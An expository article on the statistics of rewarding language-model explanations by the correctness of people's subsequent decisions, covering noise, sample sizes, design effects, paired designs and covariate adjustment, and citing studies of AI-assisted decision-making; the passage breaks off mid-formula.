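# Noise, sample size and cost when explanations are rewarded by the decisions people make

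## How an explanation is rewarded by the decision that follows it

Many people now use language models, which are AI systems that write text, as advisers. A doctor, teacher or forum moderator may read a model's explanation and then decide what to do. Developers usually train these models on preferences. People compare two outputs and say which one they like better, and training makes outputs of the preferred kind more common. Developers can also score an explanation by showing it to a person, letting that person decide, and giving the explanation 1 point if the decision is correct and 0 if it is not. This score is a *decision reward*.

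Whether anyone can train a model this way depends largely on statistics. One decision carries very little information about the explanation before it, so a developer needs many decisions and has to pay for the time people spend making them.

### One decision, step by step

Suppose someone visits a research website and reads a short forum post. The writer says they are stuck on a final project, building a CPU in Quartus (software for designing chips). The professor never taught the tools, a scholarship depends on the grade, and the writer wants help understanding the work. Below the post, the site shows a list of cues from a language model, each beginning with "Look for". The visitor presses "Human-written" or "AI-written", and the site then reveals the answer. An AI wrote this post, so the list of cues gets a reward of 1 if the visitor pressed "AI-written" and 0 otherwise.

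The post comes from *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (Shu, Guo and colleagues, 2026), which describes training a language model on about 21,000 decisions of this kind. The post is the *case*, the item that someone has to decide about. The list of cues is the *explanation*, the visitor is the *recipient*, and the button press is the *decision*. The *ground truth* is the correct answer, which Shu and colleagues knew because they took human posts from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and had a model write an AI counterpart to each one from a summary. A decision reward can be computed only when someone can establish the correct answer.

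Different models wrote different lists for the Quartus post, and two of the lists cite the same sentence, in which the writer denies wanting someone else to do the project. One list calls it a "carefully balanced" disclaimer, which nudges the recipient towards "AI-written". The other calls it "common in genuine student queries", which nudges the recipient the other way. Both lists sound sensible, but only one is likely to help.

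The relevant quantity is *recipient accuracy*, the probability that a recipient drawn from the target population decides correctly, given a case and an explanation. If 70% of the population would answer correctly after reading the first list and 45% after reading the second, the *accuracy gap* between the two lists is 25 percentage points. We cannot determine either percentage from a single visitor's button press.

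In symbols, let *x* be the case, *y* its ground truth, *e* the explanation and *a* the recipient's decision. Recipient accuracy is

*q*(*x*, *e*) = P(*a* = *y*, given *x* and *e*).

The language model in training is the *explanation policy*, π. It does not have one fixed explanation for each case. It assigns a probability to every explanation it could write and draws one. The objective of training is to make the following average as large as possible:

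*J*(π) = E[*q*(*x*, *e*)],

where E stands for the average over cases and over the explanations that the policy draws for them. The average over recipients is already inside *q*. If the policy wrote each of the two Quartus lists half the time, its expected score on that case would be 57.5%. If there were only one other case, and recipients got it right 61% of the time, *J* would be 59.25%.

*Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) describes a decision by the actions open to a person, the possible states of the world, and a utility that scores each pairing of action and state. Scoring decisions as right or wrong is a special case of this. In the paper's example, a doctor decides whether to order a biopsy. Ordering one scores 1 if the disease is present and 0 if it is absent, while holding off scores a fixed value in between. The paper defines the "behavioral value"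 of an explanation as the average score of people who have it minus the average score of people who do not.

Guo and colleagues also prove a result that explains why the reward has to come from people. An explanation computed from the case and the model's prediction adds nothing for an ideal reasoner who has both and knows exactly how they relate to the truth. Explanations can still help real people, who overlook things and misjudge what they see. But how much an explanation helps them depends on what they overlook, and learning that requires observing people or having a good model of their behaviour.

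### How either signal trains a model

For a *preference rating*, a person sees the same post with two lists of cues and picks the better list. The rater needs no ground truth and does not have to decide who wrote the post. Each rating also compares two explanations directly, unlike a decision reward. A recipient who has seen the answer cannot decide on the same post afresh, so the developer has to test the other list on someone else, who may be better or worse at the task.

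After that, the two signals can enter training in much the same way. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the usual recipe in three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect preference ratings and use them to train a *reward model*, a second model that predicts how people would rate a new output. Finally, they score the language model's outputs with the reward model and adjust the language model to produce outputs that score higher.

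The policy writes several explanations of one case, perhaps eight, and each receives a score. A training algorithm then adjusts the policy's internal numbers to make the explanations with above-average scores slightly more probable and the others slightly less. This process repeats over many cases. The algorithm uses only the scores, not the reasons for them, so it also reinforces explanations that scored well by luck.

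Developers use a reward model because people cannot judge every output that training produces. A developer who wants to use decisions can build a reward model called a *decision simulator*, which learns from recorded human decisions to predict what a recipient will decide, given a case and an explanation. The developer could instead show every sampled explanation to a recipient and pass the raw 1 or 0 to the training algorithm. For preferences, methods such as direct preference optimization also avoid a separate reward model by adjusting the language model on the rated pairs themselves.

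Lambert also describes a newer kind of training with *verifiable rewards*, which depend on whether the model's output passes an automatic check. A decision reward also relies on a known answer, but the answer being checked is a person's rather than the model's. The difference matters because a model can become very good at spotting AI-written text without learning to write anything that helps a reader spot it.

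### Explanations that people like and explanations that help

Researchers want to reward explanations by the decisions people make mainly because easier measures have been poor predictors of whether an explanation improves those decisions. Guo and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 370 studies of AI-assisted decisions, in which providing an explanation did not significantly improve decision quality. Many explanation methods had looked good on other criteria, such as how understandable users found them.

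*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) gives the most direct comparison between how much people like explanations and how much the explanations help them. In the study, 102 people each looked at 24 photographs of meals and judged whether fat made up at least a stated percentage of the nutrients on the plate. Most of them got recommendations from a simulated AI that was correct 75% of the time, and 65 also got explanations. These 65 saw "inductive" explanations for 12 questions, which showed four photographs of plates that the AI treated as similar, and "deductive" explanations for the other 12, which listed the ingredients that the AI had recognised.

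People liked the ingredient lists better. Of those who saw both types, 63% preferred the AI that gave the lists, 65% trusted it more and 68% found it more helpful. Their decisions did not follow the same pattern:

| | Similar photographs | Ingredient lists |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct decisions when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

Only the difference in the lower row was statistically significant. Since the AI was right three times out of four, people were correct about 74% of the time overall with the photographs and 73% with the lists. Overall accuracy therefore gave them no reason to prefer either type of explanation, but they clearly preferred the one that left them more exposed to the AI's mistakes.

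The ratings also changed with the task. In a separate experiment, Buçinca and colleagues had 183 people predict the AI's answer instead of judging the meal themselves. This time 62% said they would rather work with the AI that showed photographs. A developer who trained on preferences from that experiment would have pushed the model in the opposite direction.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested ways of making people think before they accept advice. The 199 participants looked at meals, picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a substitute. Two simple designs showed the AI's suggestion and explanation at once. Three "cognitive forcing" designs made people wait 30 seconds, click to see the suggestion, or commit to their own answer first. When the AI was wrong, people found the right ingredient 27% of the time with the forcing designs and 8%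 with the simple ones. People without any AI found it 49% of the time on the same questions. The paper reports that the designs that reduced overreliance most received the least favourable ratings.

This result is often cited in its short form, which calls for some caution. Across all questions, the two groups of designs performed about equally, at 57% and 56%. Participants rated the forcing designs as significantly more complex, but the lower ratings for trust and preference were significant only among people who enjoy effortful thinking. The evidence for the trade-off is mostly correlational. When the AI was wrong, people tended to do better with the designs they trusted and preferred less. The forcing designs changed the timing of the explanation but not its content, so the experiment is better evidence about ratings of an interface than about ratings of wording.

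Newer results are mixed. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave 27 people visual puzzles and revealed the AI's help in stages. Seeing the AI's answer raised accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8%. Adding an explanation left accuracy about the same, at 48.8%, but raised average confidence from 3.61 to 3.81 on a five-point scale. When the same researchers used logic questions from the American law school admission test, explanations by a language model got the best ratings for understanding, clarity and trust and also led to the most correct answers, 72.5% against 48.5% with the AI's answer alone. Ratings are therefore sometimes a good guide to how much an explanation helps people decide, but a developer who collects only ratings can't tell whether they are in a given case.

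### Noise and bias

A coin toss illustrates the two kinds of error in a reward. If heads counts as 1 and tails as 0, the long-run average for a fair coin is 0.5. The *variance* is the average squared distance from that value. Every toss is 0.5 away from it, so the variance is 0.5² = 0.25. For a coin that lands heads with probability *p*, the variance is *p*(1 − *p*).

The average of *n* tosses will usually miss the true value *p* by a little. Its typical error is the *standard error*, √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For a fair coin this is 5 percentage points after 100 tosses and 2.5 points after 400, so halving the error takes four times as many tosses. This kind of error, which shrinks with more tosses, is called *noise*.

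If the person recording the tosses mistakes one tail in ten for a head, the average for a fair coin will settle at 0.55. After 10,000 tosses the standard error is only half a percentage point, but the average is still about five points too high. This error is called *bias*, and more tosses make the wrong answer look more certain without reducing the bias.

A decision reward is like a toss of a coin whose probability of heads is the recipient accuracy. It is very noisy, but its average is what the developer wants to know. Preference ratings may be biased as a measure of helpfulness. *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (2026) gives a plausible example. People in that study rated explanations of product or media recommendations, and longer explanations tended to get higher ratings, with a rank correlation of 0.458. Longer explanations may be better, but the type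 that raters liked most contained claims about the user's tastes and the recommender's workings that could not have been correct. If people reward length or plausibility for its own sake, collecting more ratings will not remove the error.

Decision rewards can also be biased. Volunteers on a website may respond differently from the professional editors the tool is being built for, and some of the ground-truth labels may be wrong. The decision reward is distinctive because, with the right recipients and correct labels, its average is exactly the recipient accuracy in the objective.

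### One bit, and mostly about something else

Each observation is still a single bit, right or wrong, and the explanation has only a small effect on it. In *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues (2020) had 300 people make 50 decisions each about whether a defendant would reoffend or whether someone had a high income. Individual accuracy averaged 65.65%, with a standard deviation of 10.92 points. Chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 6.7 points over 50 decisions. Most of the rest presumably reflects differences between the people, between the two tasks, and in whether they had AI help. Among participants who saw the AI's predictions, the accuracy of those predictions was the strongest predictor of their own accuracy, and adding an explanation made no significant difference.

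Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, found much the same with explanations written by a language model. Each of their 320 participants made 20 decisions, seeing the AI's prediction either alone or with a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation. The dataset accounted for about 10% of the variance in participants' average accuracy, after allowing for the other factors. The type of explanation accounted for about 1%, which is roughly what chance would produce with four groups of that size.

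Even a helpful explanation accounts for very little of the variance in individual decisions. Suppose half of all recipients get an explanation that leads to 55% correct decisions and the other half get one that leads to 50%, a gap that would please a developer. If a correct decision scores 1 and an incorrect one scores 0, the variance of a single decision is about 0.25. The part due to which explanation the recipient read is 0.025², or 0.000625, which is 0.25% of the total. The rest comes from the reader, the case and luck.

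## How many decisions it takes to rank explanations

The crudest way to compare two explanations is to show each to one recipient and keep whichever led to a correct decision. Suppose recipients are right 60% of the time with explanation A and 50% of the time with explanation B, an accuracy gap of 10 points. A's recipient will be right and B's wrong in 0.6 × 0.5 = 30% of comparisons, and the reverse will happen in 0.4 × 0.5 = 20%. In the other 50%, both recipients are right or both are wrong, so the developer has to toss a coin, which picks A half the time. The developer therefore ranks the two correctly in 30% + 25% = 55% of comparisons.

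For any two accuracies *p*₁ and *p*₂, where *p*₁ is the higher, the calculation is

P(correct ranking) = *p*₁(1 − *p*₂) + ½[*p*₁*p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)] = (1 + *p*₁ − *p*₂)/2.

The developer's chance of ranking the explanations correctly depends only on the gap between them. With a gap of 2 points, that chance is 51%, hardly better than guessing without looking at the decisions.

The chance of ranking two explanations correctly rises slowly as more decisions are collected. For the pair above, four decisions per explanation raise it to 61%. Reaching 80% takes about 35 decisions per explanation, and reaching 95% takes about 130. Shu and colleagues collected an average of 3.9 decisions for each pairing of a text with an explanation, so any one pairing's raw score is close to useless by itself.

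### Where the variance comes from

A decision that is right 60% of the time has a variance of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Splitting this variance into its sources is useful because some shrink only with more people and others only with more cases.

One source of noise is differences in recipients' skill. Alufaisan and colleagues asked one group of 50 people to predict, without AI help, whether defendants would reoffend. Their average accuracy was 63.7%, with a standard deviation of 9.24 points. Chance alone would produce a standard deviation of 6.8 points over 50 decisions, which leaves about 6 points for real differences in skill (√(9.24² − 6.8²) ≈ 6.3). These differences account for about 0.004 of the 0.23 variance in a single decision, or less than 2%.

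People also lean towards one answer. The volunteers who supplied Shu and colleagues' training data pressed "Human-written" about 60% of the time whatever they were reading, so they were right on 61.2% of human texts and 41.2% of AI texts. In a small sample, if one explanation policy happens to get six human texts out of ten and another gets four, this lean will produce a 4-point gap in accuracy even if their explanations are equally good.

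Cases also differ in difficulty for other reasons, and how difficult a case is depends on who reads it. The Quartus post, for example, may mislead everyone except an electrical engineer. Statisticians call this an *interaction* between recipient and case. Experiments of this kind can't separate it from chance, because nobody can decide on the same case twice as if seeing it for the first time.

The table below combines these sources for a task with 60% accuracy. The figures for skill and leaning are based on the two studies above, while those for case difficulty and the interaction are assumptions.

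| Source | Typical effect on accuracy | Variance | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient skill | ±6 points | 0.0036 | 1.5% |
| Leaning towards one answer | ±10 points | 0.0100 | 4% |
| Other case difficulty | ±15 points | 0.0225 | 9% |
| Interaction of recipient and case | ±10 points | 0.0100 | 4% |
| Explanation (two, 10 points apart) | ±5 points | 0.0025 | 1% |
| Chance | | 0.1914 | 80% |

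Chance is the largest source of noise under any plausible assumptions. If a recipient has a 60% chance of pressing one button and a 40% chance of pressing the other, even someone who knew everything about the recipient and the post could not tell which button the recipient would press. Only collecting more decisions can average out this noise.

### The sample size for comparing two groups

Now suppose a developer gives one explanation, or the explanations of one policy, to one group of recipients and a rival to another group. Each group makes *n* decisions, all by different people. The standard error of the difference between their scores is

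√([*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)]/*n*).

The usual test calls a difference significant if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero in either direction. When no real difference exists, this happens 5% of the time. To pass that threshold in 80% of studies, which is the conventional level of power, the true gap has to be another 0.84 standard errors beyond it, or 2.80 in all. Setting the gap equal to 2.80 standard errors and solving for *n* gives

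*n* per group = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / gap²,

where 7.85 is 2.80 squared and the gap is a proportion, so that 10 points is 0.10. Starting from a baseline accuracy of 55%, the formula gives these numbers:

| Accuracy gap | Accuracies compared | Decisions per group |
|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 55% and 75% | 85 |
| 10 points | 55% and 65% | 370 |
| 5 points | 55% and 60% | 1,530 |
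| 2 points | 55% and 57% | 9,700 |
| 1 point | 55% and 56% | 38,800 |

Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of decisions needed. The other factors matter much less. Raising the power to 90% requires a third more decisions. An easier task needs fewer, because decisions that are nearly always right vary less. Detecting a rise from 85% to 90%, for example, takes about 680 decisions per group instead of 1,530.

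A developer who only has to choose between two explanations needs fewer decisions than the test requires. As the first example showed, about 130 decisions for each explanation are enough to pick the better one 95% of the time when they are 10 points apart. The test requires more because it also guards against a researcher reporting a difference where none exists. The developer doesn't need that protection, because picking either of two equally good explanations loses nothing.

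### Many decisions by one person, few cases for everyone

The table assumes that every decision comes from a different person. In practice, each person who has read the instructions usually makes a dozen or more decisions, and that person's decisions resemble one another. A skilled recipient raises the score of whichever explanations they see.

The *intraclass correlation*, ρ, is the share of the variance in single decisions that comes from differences between people. If one person makes *m* decisions and the total variance is σ², the variance of that person's average is

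(σ²/*m*) × [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ].

The factor in brackets is the *design effect*, which is how many times more decisions the study needs than the simple formula gives. With 12 decisions per person and a correlation of 0.05, it is 1 + 11 × 0.05 = 1.55, so the study needs 55% more decisions. Detecting a 10-point gap then takes about 580 decisions per group, from 48 people. A 5-point gap takes about 2,400 decisions per group, from 200 people, and a 2-point gap takes about 15,000, from 1,250 people.

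Even a small correlation between one person's decisions matters when each person makes many. The figures from Alufaisan and colleagues imply a correlation of only about 0.017, but their participants made 50 decisions each, so the design effect is about 1.85 and 2,500 decisions are worth roughly 1,350 independent ones. However many decisions one person makes, they never count for more than 1/ρ independent ones, which is 20 if the correlation ρ is 0.05. Recruiting another person therefore adds more information than collecting more decisions from the last one, although it usually costs more.

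Reusing a small set of cases causes the same problem. If 200 people all judge the same 15 posts, the results are informative about those posts but much less so about posts in general. Suppose the gap between two policies averages 5 points but varies from post to post with a standard deviation of 20 points, because one policy's cues suit some posts better. With 15 posts, the choice of posts alone gives the average gap a standard error of about 5 points (20/√15), and adding recipients doesn't reduce it. With 500 posts, the standard error is 0.9 points.

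Analysts usually handle both problems with a *mixed-effects model*. Shu and colleagues fitted one to the experiment in which they tested their trained policies. In words, it is

log-odds of a correct decision = policy + true answer + (policy × true answer) + trial number + recipient + text.

The log-odds of a probability *p* is ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). On this scale, the model can add effects without producing probabilities below 0 or above 1. The product of policy and true answer allows a policy to help more with AI texts than with human ones, and the trial number allows for learning. The last two terms are *random intercepts*, which give each recipient and each text an offset. The model assumes that the offsets follow a bell curve around zero and estimates its width. Recipients and texts are *crossed*, meaning that many recipients read each text and each recipient reads many texts, so the model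 can separate a text's difficulty from a reader's skill.

Recipients who saw only the texts made 1,478 decisions, and the model's 95% confidence interval for their accuracy runs from 47.6% to 52.8%. This is almost exactly the interval that 1,478 independent decisions would give. A correlation of 0.05 would have made it more than a third wider. The recipients apparently differed very little in skill, perhaps because hardly any of them could do the task.

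A random intercept for each text assumes that a policy helps equally with every text, on the log-odds scale and once the true answer is accounted for. A *random slope* lets the policy's effect vary between texts. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a study of how an AI's confidence affects the people it advises, used both random intercepts and random slopes for its participants. Leaving out slopes for texts probably did little harm to Shu and colleagues' results, because they tested every policy on the same 678 texts. With 15 or 20 cases, leaving them out could make a result look far more certain than it is.

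### The gaps that experiments find

The number of decisions a developer needs depends mainly on the size of the gaps, which are small on average. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, pooled experiments that compared people who got an AI's advice with people who got the same kind of advice plus an explanation. Across 7,706 people, the explanation improved performance by 0.09 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16). Scores in such experiments typically have a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points, so this is a gain of roughly 1 percentage point. Detecting a gain of that size takes 38,800 independent decisions per group, as shown in the table above.

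Even this may be too optimistic. Haag also rated each study's risk of bias, for instance from unclear random assignment or from excluding participants afterwards. The average effect was 0.05 in the studies with low risk, 0.11 in those with some concerns and 0.28 in those with high risk. Without the high-risk studies, the overall estimate fell to 0.07 and its confidence interval included zero.

Guo and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, in which explanations made no significant difference. It covers 370 results from 106 experiments, and people with AI help did much better than people without it, by 0.64 standard deviations. The finding on explanations doesn't contradict Haag, because the experiments with explanations and those without also differed in tasks, participants and much else, which would make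 a difference of 0.09 very hard to see. Vaccaro and colleagues also point out that some studies estimated accuracy from as many as 500 images and others from as few as 15, and that the weights in their meta-analysis did not take this into account.

Gaps in accuracy can be small even when an explanation changes what people do. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) found that explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, which left little net improvement. If an AI is right 70% of the time and an explanation makes people follow it 6 points more often whether it is right or wrong, accuracy rises by only 0.7 × 6 − 0.3 × 6 = 2.4 points. Marusich and colleagues' study of persuasive explanations fits this pattern. People followed the AI significantly more often when it gave a neutral explanation than when it gave only a prediction, but their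 accuracy did not improve, possibly because their reliance on its wrong predictions grew at least as much as their reliance on its right ones.

Most experiments are too small to find gaps of 1 or 2 points. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues, 2022) reports a pilot study of lending decisions that divided 121 people among three conditions. Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024) calculated in *Are You Really Sure?* that they needed 90 people to detect an effect of 0.6 standard deviations, which they call moderate. In their first study, 94 people predicted incomes with an AI's advice, and showing the AI's confidence made no significant difference to accuracy. The study would have needed about 3,900 people if the true effect had been 0.09 standard deviations, the effect Haag found for explanations.

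A larger study compared ways of showing how sure an AI is. In the first experiment in *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making* (Marusich, Bakdash and colleagues, 2023), 445 people each made 40 decisions about someone's income, credit risk or school results. Those who saw the AI's uncertainty as well as its prediction were more accurate than those who saw only the prediction (*p* = 0.049). The test statistic implies an effect of about 0.27 standard deviations, probably 2 or 3 points. That is a real improvement by the standards of this field, but it only just reached significance. If the true effect were exactly the size observed, a repeat of the experiment would have about an even chance of finding it again.

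The table below gives the smallest gap that each experiment had an 80% chance of detecting, assuming 60% accuracy and an intraclass correlation of 0.02. The figures are rough, and those for the 2023 study are probably too high because its participants were more than 60% accurate.

| Experiment | People per group | Decisions each | Smallest detectable gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jakubik and colleagues | 40 | 12 | 10 points |
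| Ma and colleagues, first study | 47 | 20 | 7 points |
| Marusich and colleagues, 2026 | 80 | 20 | 6 points |
| Alufaisan and colleagues, each dataset | 50 | 50 | 5 points |
| Marusich and colleagues, 2023, first experiment | 149 | 40 | 3 points |
| Marusich and colleagues, 2023, second experiment | 300 | 40 | 2 points |

Alufaisan and colleagues write that a lack of statistical power did not cause their null result. That is fair for gaps of 5 points or more, but their experiment could easily have missed a gain of 2 points. The last row is the most discouraging for anyone hoping to rank explanations by their wording. In that experiment, 600 people saw the AI's uncertainty as either a single value or a range, shown with either a needle or a plot of dots. Neither choice made a significant difference. Giving people new information had helped a little in the first experiment, but any benefit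 from changing its presentation was too small for even a study of this size to detect.

Some gaps are much larger. In *Beyond Accuracy*, four groups of 21 to 23 people got advice from AIs that were each right 66% of the time but differed in how well their confidence separated right answers from wrong. After the advice, the groups' accuracy ranged from 67% to 78%. An 11-point gap is detectable even in groups that small, especially when people answer both before and after the advice.

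The difference seems to depend partly on what people already know. Guo and colleagues reanalysed two earlier experiments and found that all three types of explanation reliably improved decisions about which texts were deceptive. Explanations hardly helped people judge whether a text was positive or negative, and contained little that people hadn't already worked out. People are poor at spotting deception without help, which leaves plenty of room for improvement. In one dataset on deceptive hotel reviews described in *Beyond AI advice* (2026), they were right 51.1% of the time. Dermatologists in another of that paper's datasets did no better with AI advice and an explanation than with the advice alone.

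The averages in the meta-analyses should therefore not be taken as a limit on what training can achieve. Most of the explanations Haag counted showed which inputs had influenced a model, what change would have altered its answer, or which past examples were similar, and nobody had trained them to improve decisions. Shu and colleagues did train for that, and their best policy beat the next best by more than 8 points. A developer can plan for gaps of 5 to 10 points between a trained policy and an untrained one, but should expect much smaller gaps between two good policies or two versions of the same one.

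### Many candidates and lucky winners

Developers rarely compare just two policies. Eight policies make 28 pairs. If all eight were equally good and the developer tested each pair at the usual 5% level, there would be about a 50% chance that at least one pair would look significantly different.

The simplest remedy, the *Bonferroni correction*, divides the 5% by the number of comparisons. Each of the 28 tests must then be significant at the 0.18% level, and the constant in the sample-size formula rises from 7.85 to about 15.7. Detecting a 10-point gap takes about 750 independent decisions per policy instead of 370, or 6,000 for all eight. Tukey's test, which Alufaisan and colleagues and both of the Marusich studies used, is designed for comparing every pair and needs slightly fewer. A developer who only wants to know whether each of seven new policies beats the current one makes just seven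 comparisons and needs even fewer decisions.

Corrections limit false discoveries, but they don't make the estimated gaps accurate. If the true gap is 2 points, between 55% and 57%, a study with 370 decisions per group has a standard error of 3.65 points, so only an observed gap of at least 7.2 points will count as significant. Fewer than 9% of such studies will find one. In those that do, the observed gap averages 8.8 points, more than four times the true one, and about one in 14 of these significant results favours the wrong policy.

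The statisticians Andrew Gelman and John Carlin call these problems *type M* errors, which get the magnitude of an effect wrong, and *type S* errors, which get its sign wrong. Both become common when a study is too small for the effect being measured. Ma and colleagues based their assumed effect of 0.6 on a pilot study, as many researchers do. Pilots are small, so an effect that stands out in one is likely to be exaggerated, which would make the main study too small as well.

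Picking the best-scoring of many explanations exaggerates its accuracy in the same way, even without a significance test. Suppose a policy writes eight explanations of one post, recipients are right 55% of the time with each, and each explanation gets four decisions. The chance that any one explanation scores four out of four is 0.55⁴, or 9.2%, but the chance that at least one of the eight does is 1 − (1 − 0.092)⁸, or 54%. The top score among the eight averages 88%, which is 33 percentage points above their true accuracy.

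If one of the eight explanations really is better, four decisions each are seldom enough to identify it. If its accuracy is 65% and the other seven are at 55%, it ranks first about 20% of the time, with ties broken at random, compared with 12.5% for picking without any data. With 100 decisions each, or 800 in all for this one post, it ranks first about 72% of the time.

A developer can correct an inflated score by testing the winner again on new people. The new decisions had no part in choosing the winner, so their average is an unbiased estimate. Shu and colleagues did this for policies, testing their trained models on new texts with newly collected decisions. A developer who reports the scores used to choose the winner will nearly always overstate how well it performs.

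### Ranking policies and ranking single explanations

The conclusions from these numbers differ greatly for policies and for single explanations. To compare two policies, a developer can spread the decisions over hundreds of cases. With 12 decisions per person and a correlation of 0.05, detecting a 10-point gap takes about 100 people in total, and detecting a 5-point gap takes about 400. Research teams routinely recruit that many people. In Shu and colleagues' experiment, the two leading policies received about 3,800 decisions each, several times the number needed to detect an 8-point gap.

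To compare two explanations of a single case, the developer needs a different person for every decision. Detecting a 10-point gap between two explanations of one post takes about 750 people, and training would require thousands of these comparisons. In one pass over their training texts, Shu and colleagues' algorithm generated eight explanations for each of about 1,130 texts, or about 9,000 in total. At 370 decisions per explanation, scoring them directly would take more than 3 million decisions. Their website collected about 21,000 decisions in four months, so at that rate the scoring would take about 50 years, and the next pass would produce another 9,000 explanations to score.

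Fewer decisions are needed when the gap between explanations is large. If recipients are right 70% of the time with one explanation and 45% with another, as in the earlier example of the Quartus post, about 58 decisions each are enough for a significance test, and about 12 each are enough to identify the better explanation nine times out of ten. But the developer does not know in advance which cases have gaps that large, and searching for them with a few decisions per explanation mostly turns up explanations that did well by chance. Better study designs, statistical adjustment and dropping unpromising explanations early all reduce the number of decisions needed, though not by a factor of a hundred.

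Comparing policies works because the errors on separate cases largely cancel. A developer who collects 600 decisions on each policy and spreads them over 300 posts has two decisions per post for each policy, which is far too few to rank the explanations of a single post. But each policy's average over all 300 posts is still accurate to within about 4 or 5 points.

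## How study design and statistical adjustment reduce the noise

A developer who compares two policies can reduce noise at no extra cost by testing both on the same posts. If each policy gets its own random selection, one may get easier posts. Differences between posts, including the lean towards "Human-written", make up about 13% of the variance in a single decision in the breakdown above. These differences cancel when both policies explain the same posts, so detecting a 10-point gap takes about 320 decisions per policy instead of 370.

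Using the same posts for every policy helps much more when there are few posts. If each policy had its own 15 posts, differences in difficulty alone would give the gap between policies a standard error of about 6.6 points, however many people took part. Sharing the posts removes this error, although one policy's cues may still happen to suit those 15 posts unusually well.

### Testing both policies on the same people

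A developer can also show every recipient explanations from both policies. A skilled recipient then raises both scores equally, so skill drops out of the difference. If each person makes *m* decisions, half with each policy, and the intraclass correlation is ρ, the study needs only this fraction of the decisions it would need if each person saw one policy:

(1 − ρ) / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ).

With 12 decisions per person and a correlation of 0.05, the fraction is 0.61. Detecting a 10-point gap then takes about 350 decisions per policy instead of 580, and about 60 people in total instead of about 100. When recipients hardly differ in skill, as in Shu and colleagues' experiment, the required sample barely shrinks.

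Nobody can judge the same post afresh twice, so each recipient has to see one policy's explanations on some posts and the other's on different posts, with the two sets swapped for half of the recipients. Random ordering keeps general practice from biasing the comparison, because both policies benefit from it equally, but it doesn't prevent bias from lessons that carry over from one policy to the other. Someone who learns from a good explanation that AI-written posts often contain carefully balanced disclaimers will keep looking for them when the other policy's explanation never mentions them. This improves the decisions made with the weaker policy's explanations, so the measured gap is too small, and collecting more decisions doesn't correct it.

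Shu and colleagues avoided carry-over between policies by assigning each participant to only one. They estimated a practice effect of about 0.05 percentage points per decision, which was not significantly different from zero. This suggests that general practice mattered little, but the study couldn't measure carry-over because nobody switched policies.

Separate groups have their own weakness, because a fair comparison requires them to be alike. Random assignment ensures this only for policies tested at the same time, and Shu and colleagues did not run all seven of their conditions on the website at once. People who saw only the text made about 18 decisions each, compared with 12 for people who saw the best policy's explanations. The text-only group may have continued longer because they had less to read, or they may have been a different kind of visitor.

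### Adjusting for skill and difficulty

If a developer already knows something that predicts whether people will decide correctly, a calculation can remove that part of the noise afterwards. Technology companies do this routinely with a method called CUPED, short for Controlled-experiment Using Pre-Experiment Data. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Ensuring Trustworthy Online A/B Testing*, give the basic form. Let *X* be a *covariate*, a quantity measured before the experiment, such as a recipient's score on a short test. Then

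adjusted accuracy = group's accuracy − θ × (group's average *X* − everyone's average *X*).

If one group happened to do better on the test, the formula subtracts part of that chance advantage from its score. The best value of θ is the covariance of *X* with the outcome divided by the variance of *X*. Random assignment makes the correction zero on average, so the correction adds no bias. *Zero to Hero* (2021) gives the share of variance removed as the squared correlation between the correction and the original estimate. If the covariate has a correlation of *r* with the outcome, the study needs 1 − *r*² times as many observations as it would without the correction. A correlation of 0.5 reduces the number needed by 25%, but a correlation of 0.1 reduces it by only 1%.

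Companies can greatly reduce noise because past behaviour predicts many of the things they measure. For example, someone who searches fifty times one week will probably search a lot the next. *Covariance Estimation and its Application in Large-Scale Online Controlled Experiments* (2021) reports that the researchers who introduced CUPED cut the variance of people's query counts by more than 45% by adjusting for their queries from an earlier week.

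Right-or-wrong decisions are much less predictable. In the breakdown above, chance makes up 80% of the variance, so even a covariate that gave the exact probability of each decision being correct would reduce the number of decisions needed by only 20%. For a 45% reduction, these probabilities would need a standard deviation of about 33 percentage points, so the outcomes of most decisions would be close to certain in advance. Pankratev and Arora (2026), in *CUPED on Steroids*, derive a ceiling of this general kind for experiments that switch whole groups between treatments.

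A realistic covariate falls far short of the ceiling. Suppose each recipient first judges ten posts without explanations and then makes 12 decisions that count. If skill has a standard deviation of 6 points, ten decisions measure it so poorly that θ is only 0.13. The adjustment then reduces the number of decisions needed by about 2%, but the test nearly doubles the number each person makes, from 12 to 22. Measuring the difficulty of posts is more worthwhile because each measurement can be reused for every later recipient, but it helps little if both policies already explain the same posts.

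*Item response models*, which come from educational testing, estimate skill and difficulty together. A common version is

P(correct) = *c* + (1 − *c*) / (1 + e^(−*d*(*s* − *b*))),

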